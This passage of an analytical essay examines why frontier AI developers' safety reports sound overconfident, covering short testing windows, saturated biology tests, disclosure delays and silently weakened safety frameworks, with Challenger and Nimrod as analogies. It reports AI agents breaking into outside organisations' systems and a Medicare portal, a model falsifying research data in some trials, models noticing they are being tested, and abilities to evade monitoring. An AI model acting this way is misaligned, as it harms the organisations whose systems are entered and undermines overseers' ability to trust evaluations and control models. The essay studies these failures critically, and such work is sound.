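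Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 300 of the transcripts at random would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of opening one of the six. But nobody needed to read transcripts to find out whether the machines were connected to the internet, and Anthropic listed checking the connections beforehand among the steps that could have prevented the incidents.

The first count of incidents was also too low. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had warned in July that its account reflected its current understanding, so it had not claimed the count was final.

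A gap in Anthropic's weapons filters undermined another assurance. For eleven months, starting when Anthropic released Opus 4, the filters did not run on some of its traffic. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader who accepted all of the Opus 4 card's reasoning about the model could still have been wrong about how well the safeguards protected it.

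### How long disclosure took

When a failure disproves a developer's safety assurances, outsiders keep trusting them until the developer discloses the failure. Anthropic identified its first three incidents by 24 July, tried to contact the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

OpenAI took much longer in the Australian Medicare case. In June, it asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had obtained patient records. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed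 a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there first saw the message the next day.

The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, the date of the breach in American time. OpenAI may not have known about the incident for up to 55 of those days, but it did know for at least 29. It said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour by its models, but none covered the Medicare incident, so readers had no reason to suspect from them that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's reporting policy has a slower track for cases that affect outsiders, which would explain the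 omission.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he had concluded it was better to tell those affected, even with only partial information. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed another incident, an attack on a wiki, only after Reuters had revealed it.

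Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. Outsiders can therefore count only the failures that a developer looks for and discloses, or that a victim or journalist finds, so the true number may be higher. The law may not close this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

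### Reports that admit doubt

Developers do not always overstate what they know. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found the evidence "generally clearly represented", although METR wanted more analysis in places. The same company could thus present its evidence well on one danger and poorly on another in the same month, so a verdict on one section does not necessarily apply to everything a developer publishes.

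On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed errors in its own processes when it reported on Mythos Preview. Developers themselves disclosed several of the facts that critics use against them, including the Mythos 5 result that Simula highlighted and the gap in Anthropic's weapons filters.

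Developers have also deliberately erred on the side of caution, as in their classifications of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. But a developer that is cautious about one danger can still be overconfident about another. OpenAI was cautious about what ChatGPT agent could do in biology, but a year later it trusted its own test environment too much.

Admitting a limitation also does little good if the conclusion stays the same. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August risk report, thezvi complained that Anthropic at several points conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. Anthropic could answer that some of its conclusions did change. Besides raising its misalignment rating, it rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February. A news item on Webull noted that Anthropic was less confident in that assessment than before because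 its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements.

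## How much of the overconfidence comes from lack of time, money and methods?

Lack of time, money and good tests explains much of why developers' evidence is thin. It explains less well why they don't admit this in their reports, although the strongest version of this explanation accounts for both.

Suppose Heron's developer plans to release it in three weeks, and its testers have a list of 40 tests. They finish 25, find nothing alarming, and describe those 25 in the system card. They leave out the other 15 because they have no results to report, and may not even feel that they have omitted anything. Readers see 25 reassuring results and a conclusion that seems to follow from them. A shortage of time could therefore bias a report toward reassurance without anyone intending it, because a test that nobody ran cannot reveal a dangerous ability.

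### Testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but people testing o3 had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one of the o3 testers: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

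The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had done some of its most demanding tests only on older, weaker models. In these tests, the company trains a model further on specialist data to see how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that doesn't run them on its newer models may underestimate what those models can do. A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model.

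OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Outside testers have often had little time since then, but it has not shrunk steadily. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

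| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
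| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

METR's three weeks with o3 seem to conflict with the Financial Times report, though the newspaper's sources may have been other testers who had less time. The list also omits tests whose length nobody disclosed. Still, all of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as adequate for most tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

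In three days with Astra, Apollo used automation to run 10,000 trials of one simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of them, or 0.17 per cent, and with that many trials, sampling error leaves a range of only about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. But at Astra's two highest reasoning settings, 41 and 51 per cent of Apollo's samples contained remarks that it was being tested. If Astra behaved better for that reason, another 10,000 automated trials would be just as misleading. Apollo concluded that, given the high awareness of testing and the short time available, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

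The UK's AI Security Institute also ran short of time to test Astra. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it could not finish testing whether Astra would be hard to monitor on long tasks with tools.

### Tests that no longer separate models

More time would not help much if testers spent it on the wrong tests. A test is useful only if a dangerous model and a safe one would score differently. When Heron's predecessors failed a set of biology questions, their developer had good evidence that they could not guide a novice through laboratory work. Researchers call a test saturated once every new model passes it. The developer then learns almost nothing from another pass, because a model can know the answers and still be of little use to a novice in the laboratory.

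When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described this problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

OpenAI had similar trouble with Astra. It used four tests to judge whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat, and Astra passed the company's threshold on three. OpenAI believed that two of those three might be saturated and was considering retiring them. One of those two had 60 questions and a threshold of 80 per cent. Astra answered 63 per cent correctly and passed only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90 per cent. OpenAI counts refusals this way to avoid underestimating a model. It classified Astra as "High" in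 biology as a precaution.

For the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI introduced three new tests based on unpublished laboratory data and retired two old ones. In one of the old tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a label in the test's software included the words "single_true". The new tests avoid some of the old tests' faults, but they have no track record. OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold for each was difficult, and it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three thresholds, which OpenAI expects to revise as it learns more.

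### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is to test them in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

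Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

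Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. If their model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 (a 26 per cent reduction in the success rate) and 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and they had a higher completion rate than people without it on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

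The trial ended on 22 August 2025. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks because OpenAI released it while the trial was running. By the time the paper came out on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. Anthropic, which supported the trial, also said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer deciding whether to release Heron this month has to choose between quick tests that Heron will pass anyway and a careful trial of models that people may have stopped using.

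### The price of watching the models

Developers also learn about a model by monitoring what it does, which takes computing power they could use for research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. In August it began monitoring all other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

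OpenAI also said its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many of Astra's other workloads were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, since stricter containment can delay the tests that a developer needs for its safety report.

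Before the incident, OpenAI monitored mainly internal use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every run that used tools. This was a sensible way to ration limited computing power, but it left the company with less evidence about everything else. OpenAI found the extra computing power within weeks of deciding it was needed, so the earlier gap came at least partly from a judgment about what was worth paying for.

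### What it costs to admit a gap

Even a developer with no time or money to spare can write a sentence admitting that its evidence is thin. Heron's testers could write, "We planned 40 tests and finished 25", and list the rest. This would take no research, because they know which tests they cut. OpenAI included the caveats from Apollo and the AI Security Institute in Astra's system card, even though the testers had run out of time before the release.

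Some of the failures in earlier reports would also have been easy to avoid, so lack of resources is a poor explanation for them. Anthropic could simply have asked the 16 staff in its survey for probabilities, and checking whether its test machines were online would have taken far less work than a laboratory trial.

A developer could reply that working out how uncertain it is also takes expert time, and the trial supports this. Hong and colleagues registered a detailed analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI. They later compared several statistical models to check whether the estimate changed. The paper appeared almost six months after the last session. A team with three days to test a model could not do this, and if it made up a range instead, readers might trust the numbers more than they should.

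This is a good reason to leave out a probability, but not to leave out the gap in testing. Testers need expert help to say that there is a 15 per cent chance that Heron is over a threshold, but not to say that they never tried giving Heron better tools. The caveat has to be specific. "Further testing could change our conclusions" is true of every model, so readers learn nothing about Heron from it. Testers can make the caveat useful by naming the missing test and explaining how its result could change the conclusion. Writing this might take them an afternoon.

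### If shortage were the whole cause

If developers are overconfident only because they lack resources, the same company should qualify its claims more carefully when it has more time. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in general releases could test this. If lack of resources is the only cause, each company's next system card should name more of the tests it could not run, and give clearer reasons for its confidence, than the cards it wrote in a hurry.

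On 9 September, six days after publishing its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the alignment section and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The writers may have run out of time before release and made the change once they had a few more days, or OpenAI may have been responding to critics.

If lack of time causes overconfidence, reports not tied to a release should also be more careful. The evidence so far is mixed. METR faulted Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which accompanied a new policy rather than a new model, but was mostly satisfied with the company's sabotage report from the same month. Anthropic may have had better methods for studying sabotage, which would fit an explanation based on resources.

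If haste causes writers to omit caveats, they should omit them from alarming results as often as from reassuring ones. For example, they should be as likely to leave out that the testers ran a test only once when it suggests that Heron is dangerous as when it suggests that Heron is safe. If developers carefully qualify alarming results but state reassuring ones flatly, a shortage of time would not explain the difference. Nor would it explain why a report omits gaps that testers had already listed if the company had months to write it.

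## How much of it is strategic misrepresentation?

Outsiders can't tell how much is strategic misrepresentation, because a deliberately slanted report can look the same as an honest mistake. Developers have strong motives to slant what they publish, and they have often failed to spell out how they weakened their own safety frameworks. But no court or regulator appears to have found that a frontier developer knowingly misstated a model's danger in a safety report, and no leaked document appears to show a developer doing so.

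### What would count as evidence of intent

Research on large construction projects, which usually cost more than planned, can help define strategic misrepresentation. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) contrasts strategic misrepresentation, such as lowering a cost estimate to get a project approved, with optimism bias, in which people believe their own overly optimistic forecasts. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes optimism bias as self-deception. A consultant told Flyvbjerg that when he asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low, the engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

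Admissions like that are rare, so in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2005) Flyvbjerg looked for a pattern in the errors. On average, rail projects cost 44.7 per cent more than planners had estimated and carried 51.4 per cent fewer passengers. Nine in ten transport projects went over budget, and the overruns did not shrink over 70 years. If planners had merely lacked good methods, they should have overestimated costs about as often as they underestimated them, and their estimates should have improved with practice.

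Errors that consistently run in one direction are evidence against poor methods as the cause, but optimism would also produce them. Flyvbjerg thought experts would eventually have learned from such consistent mistakes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo replied that experts may not learn. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that optimism and deliberate distortion both matter, and that distortion is likely to dominate when the stakes and the pressure from the organisation are high. Frontier developers work under these conditions, which makes misrepresentation more plausible but does not show that it occurs.

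Flyvbjerg's test would be hard to repeat on AI developers. Their known errors mostly understated risk, as when OpenAI called its test environment highly isolated. But excessive caution is harder to discover. If Claude Opus 4 never needed its stronger safeguards, nothing would have happened to reveal the mistake. Most known errors could therefore be understatements of risk even if developers overstated it just as often.

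To prove intent, an investigator would have to show that the people who approved a report knew of a doubt and left it out or softened it to influence a decision. Suppose a draft of Heron's system card says that the testers used only one set of tools. An executive deletes the sentence and writes to a colleague that it would delay the release. That message would prove intent in a way that the published card alone would not.

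OpenAI left the Medicare breach out of its September reports on misaligned behaviour even though it knew about the breach at the time. This doesn't prove that the company meant to mislead, because it reports such cases on a slower track, which could explain the omission.

### Motives to understate danger and to overstate it

A developer that plays down a danger may be able to release its model sooner and with cheaper safeguards. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. If delaying a release reduced that revenue by 5 per cent for a month, the company would lose about $135 million. By comparison, California's maximum penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million.

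Critics also accuse developers of exaggerating danger. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, Mint pointed out that the company had built and tested the model and stood to gain if people thought it was brilliant. OpenAI had made a similar claim in 2019, when it called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, then released it later that year without disaster. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's research director at the time.

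Mint nevertheless found reasons to believe the warning about Mythos. Anthropic said the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Software companies can check such a claim, and several, including Anthropic's direct competitor Google, joined its project to fix flaws before a wider release. A real danger could still be good for business, since Anthropic planned eventually to charge participants five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor.

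Another version of the charge is about regulation. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that some people in the industry see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to shape AI to his liking and shut out competitors. Strict rules can shut out competitors if only rich companies can afford to follow them, but California's SB 53 is a poor example because it exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei answered those who call him an alarmist by saying that people can already verify some of his claims, while others depend on the future.

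Warnings can also harm the company that gives them. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

A developer can act on both motives at once by exaggerating what a model could do and understating the risk that remains after safeguards. For example, Heron's developer might impress customers by claiming that Heron can break into almost any computer, and reassure regulators by claiming that the company's filters make it perfectly safe to sell.

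### Why silence does not give developers away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers can force sellers to disclose even unfavourable information by treating silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers have each tested a model and privately know how likely it is to be dangerous: 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent. If all of them stay silent, a customer will assume the average, 30 per cent. The developers at 10 and 20 per cent publish their results to show that their models are safer than that. The customer now assumes an average of 40 per cent for the silent ones, so the developer at 30 per cent publishes too. That raises the average for the last two to 45 per cent, and the developer at 40 per cent publishes. Only the developer at 50 per cent is left, and the customer can infer its result even if it stays silent.

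For this to work, the customer has to know that the developers have results. Heron's developer may have run out of time for a particular test, so a missing result could mean either that the model did badly or that the test was never run. The customer also has to notice that the result is missing, which is difficult if nobody has published a list of the planned tests. Developers must be unable to distort what they do publish, and publishing must have few downsides for them. In practice, outsiders often cannot check the results, and a detailed account of a weapons test could help an attacker or a competitor.

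Readers will also assume the worst from silence only if everyone agrees on what counts as bad news. If a developer says nothing about Heron's hacking ability, a regulator may suspect that the model is dangerous, while an investor may suspect that it is weak. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly, so a developer can often omit a result without readers assuming the worst. Readers could infer more from silence if a rule required every developer to report the same named tests.

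### How a developer can gain by choosing the test

A developer can also influence a decision without hiding or falsifying anything. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with a model in which one party chooses a test and another decides what to do after seeing the result.

Imagine 100 AI systems, of which 30 are safe, though nobody knows which. A gatekeeper approves a system if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Without a test, each system has only a 30 per cent chance, so the gatekeeper rejects them all. With a perfect test, the gatekeeper approves the 30 safe ones.

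The developer instead picks a test that every safe system passes, along with three in seven of the 70 unsafe ones, so 30 safe and 30 unsafe systems pass. The gatekeeper knows exactly how lenient the test is, but it approves all 60 because each has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Without anyone lying, the developer has doubled its approvals and the gatekeeper has let through 30 unsafe systems.

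The developer can get at most 30 unsafe systems approved. If 31 passed, a pass would mean slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of safety, and the gatekeeper would reject everything. The maximum share of approvals is the share of safe systems divided by the gatekeeper's standard, which here is 30 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 60 per cent. If the gatekeeper demanded a 90 per cent chance of safety, the developer could get only about 33 systems approved, about three of them unsafe.

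A real developer may have more room to mislead than this, because readers of a system card seldom know how many dangerous models would pass a given test. If the gatekeeper wrongly believed that only one unsafe system in seven could pass, it would expect 10 unsafe systems among 40 passes. It would then put the chance that a passing system was safe at 75 per cent, when the true figure was 50.

The developer could do even better by running several tests and publishing only the best result. If an unsafe system had a three-in-seven chance of passing each of three independent tests, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of passing at least one. This selective reporting goes beyond Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, in which the gatekeeper always sees the result. It would mislead readers who thought they were seeing every result.

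Heron's developer could make a test lenient by giving the model few tools, little time or easy questions. But a team with three days to finish might choose the same test because it is quick, so a lenient test does not prove that the developer meant to persuade anyone. It would be more suspicious if the team had a stricter test ready and used the lenient one only where the result would decide a release.

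### Changes that developers did not point out

The most systematic evidence about omissions comes from developers' safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions, then followed 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, who had to act, or how binding it was.

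Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each change. Companies had published such accounts for eight of the twelve revisions. The strict standard required the account to identify the change and its direction, while the lenient standard required only a mention of the relevant group of commitments.

| Type of change | Changes | Not identified, strict reading | Not identified, lenient reading |
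|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 (70%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) | 16 (30%) |
| Newly added | 151 | 94 (62%) | 41 (27%) |
| All | 392 | 252 (64%) | 118 (30%) |

Across the twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or moved them. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, but the share was still 70 per cent without those cases.

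Companies were less likely to identify a weakening clearly than a strengthening, as one would expect if they were hiding bad news. But the gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, so companies mentioned the subjects of both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about what had changed when they weakened something. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

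These results have some weaknesses. AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had designed the rules, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. The models disagreed most about how to distinguish a clear announcement from a partial one, and the gap depends on that distinction. Some comparisons are also very small because OpenAI's revision included only two strengthenings.

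Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and notes that the people who write these accounts may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. The largest revision in the study, Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, is hard to read as simple concealment. The company did not clearly identify 58 of 86 changes, and it did not publish a marked-up comparison of the two texts, though it had for most of its other revisions. But it explained at length why it had loosened its commitments to act alone, including its promise to pause, even though this was the retreat it would have had most reason to hide.

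### The dispute over ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning this promise without drawing attention to the change.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy did not include. Obsolete also had to clarify its article, because Anthropic's version history linked to a marked-up document that discussed the change, though the page itself did not point it out.

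A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had applied ASL-3 only as a precaution. Anthropic may not have broken it on a literal reading. But the company also announced that it had ruled out Opus 4 needing ASL-4, and readers could have judged that claim better if it had defined the warning-sign tests in advance.

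The linked document makes it hard to argue that Anthropic concealed the change, though few readers would have found it. Zhu identified a clearer omission in the company's first major revision. Anthropic had originally committed to pause training or delay releases if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. In the new version, it said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not immediately put ASL-3 safeguards in place, and Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. The omission shows that Anthropic failed to disclose a weakened promise, but not why.

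### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

People tend to believe admissions that hurt the person who makes them. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned investors in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page filing was about risks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also wrote that it makes judgment calls about whether models are safe enough to release and may fail to identify abilities it should restrict.

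The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out from competitors, whereas a company can be held liable for what it says in a prospectus. This is a good reason to take the prospectus seriously, but investors who lose money are more likely to sue over a risk that the company left out than over one that it exaggerated. Ervine (2026) explains in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* that companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

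American law shields many predictions that come with meaningful warnings, but the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. For those statements, Anthropic would have to rely on "bespeaks caution", a similar doctrine that judges developed. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says that this doctrine generally requires sufficient warnings and no intent to deceive. It covers predictions that turn out wrong, but *Judicial Interpretations* notes that it doesn't protect misstatements of past facts. A warning that models might escape would therefore not excuse a false statement that none had ever escaped.

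The warning also did not visibly put investors off. WGCU reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and that they closed 17 per cent higher on the first day. Investors may already have known about the danger, dismissed the warning as legal routine, or taken it as a sign of how powerful the technology is. Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A sincere company and a merely careful one would both have published the warning, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. Holding back a finished product would be better evidence, because it costs a company more than adding a paragraph to a prospectus.

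The prospectus is more useful for comparison with safety reports. "Could pose catastrophic risks" does not contradict a rating of "low", because neither statement gives a probability. It would suggest misrepresentation if Anthropic had told investors about a specific weakness in its tests and left it out of a system card from the same month. The most specific admission that reporters picked out concerns models' possible awareness of tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, a draft said that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This is not such an omission, because Anthropic had already listed test awareness as a limitation in its August risk report.

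### What deliberate slanting would predict

If developers deliberately slant their reports, we would expect the people who approve the final wording to know of serious doubts that it leaves out. If executives are sincerely optimistic instead, they would say the same thing in private as in public. If testers' doubts never reached the executives, they would approve a misleading report in good faith. Investigators could tell these cases apart by comparing drafts, internal estimates and the messages of whoever edited the text.

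If the slant is strategic, it should also depend on who is reading. Heron's developer might tell security companies that Heron is an exceptional hacker and, in the same week and with the same evidence, tell a regulator that its hacking ability is modest. Overworked testers would have no reason to make opposite mistakes for different readers.

Deliberate omissions should also become more common shortly before a decision that the missing information could change. A rushed team might leave things out before a release, but a share sale or a vote on a new law need not affect the testers' schedule. If caveats disappeared before those events and returned afterwards, lack of time would not explain it well. Giving more time and money to a developer that omits information deliberately would not make it candid, since it could use them to find a test that Heron is more likely to pass.

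## How does the design of institutions make reports sound settled?

Honest people with enough time and money can still produce an overconfident report if their organisation loses the testers' doubts before they reach the public. This can happen in four ways: the developer assesses its own model, the release form has only yes and no as options, each summary leaves out some doubts, and anyone who wants to stop a release has to prove that the model is dangerous.

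When Heron's developer assesses Heron, its own staff decide which results to question. Suppose one test in ten gives a wrong result, which may be falsely alarming or falsely reassuring. Because the staff believe Heron is safe, they recheck every alarming result and remove the false alarms, but they see no reason to recheck the reassuring ones. Each recheck is good practice, but the false reassurances stay in the report. Anthropic did something similar when it surveyed 16 staff and followed up only with those who had given worrying answers.

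The release form has two boxes, "above" and "below" the threshold. Heron's testers think there is a 15 per cent chance that the model is above it, so they tick "below". They would tick the same box if the chance were 1 per cent. If the company releases ten unrelated models with Heron's odds, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one was wrongly marked "below".

The testers also write down 16 doubts. Their manager passes on the eight that seem most important, the head of safety passes four of those to the executives, and the executives mention two to the board. Each cut is reasonable for a busy reader, but the board never hears the other 14 doubts.

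Finally, when the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer waits for more tests if it must show that Heron is safe, but releases the model on the same evidence if the testers must show that Heron is dangerous.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only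 one.

NASA's flight record was too short to settle the disagreement. Even if the engineers were right, the 24 earlier flights had about a 79 per cent chance of all returning safely. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The forecast was much colder. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers discussed the recommendation among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that the engineers normally had to show a flight was safe, but that night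 they had to prove it was unsafe.

Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers could not prove that cold made O-ring damage more likely, because their charts focused on flights with damaged O-rings. When the commission later looked at all 24 earlier flights, it found damage on all four at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. The commission also found that the officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

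Engineers first found O-ring damage on the space shuttle in 1981. The design did not allow for any, but the shuttle had come back safely, so engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable, and flew again. When they later found worse damage, they judged it against what they had already accepted, so the standard moved a little each time without anyone having to break a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the common view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

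AI developers could drift in the same way if they judge each model against the one before it. A developer could rate the risk "very low, but higher than for the previous model" ten times in a row. Anthropic has used similar wording. It raised its rating in August 2026, but only after its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Unlike Challenger, the Nimrod had a safety case. BAE Systems had written it for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

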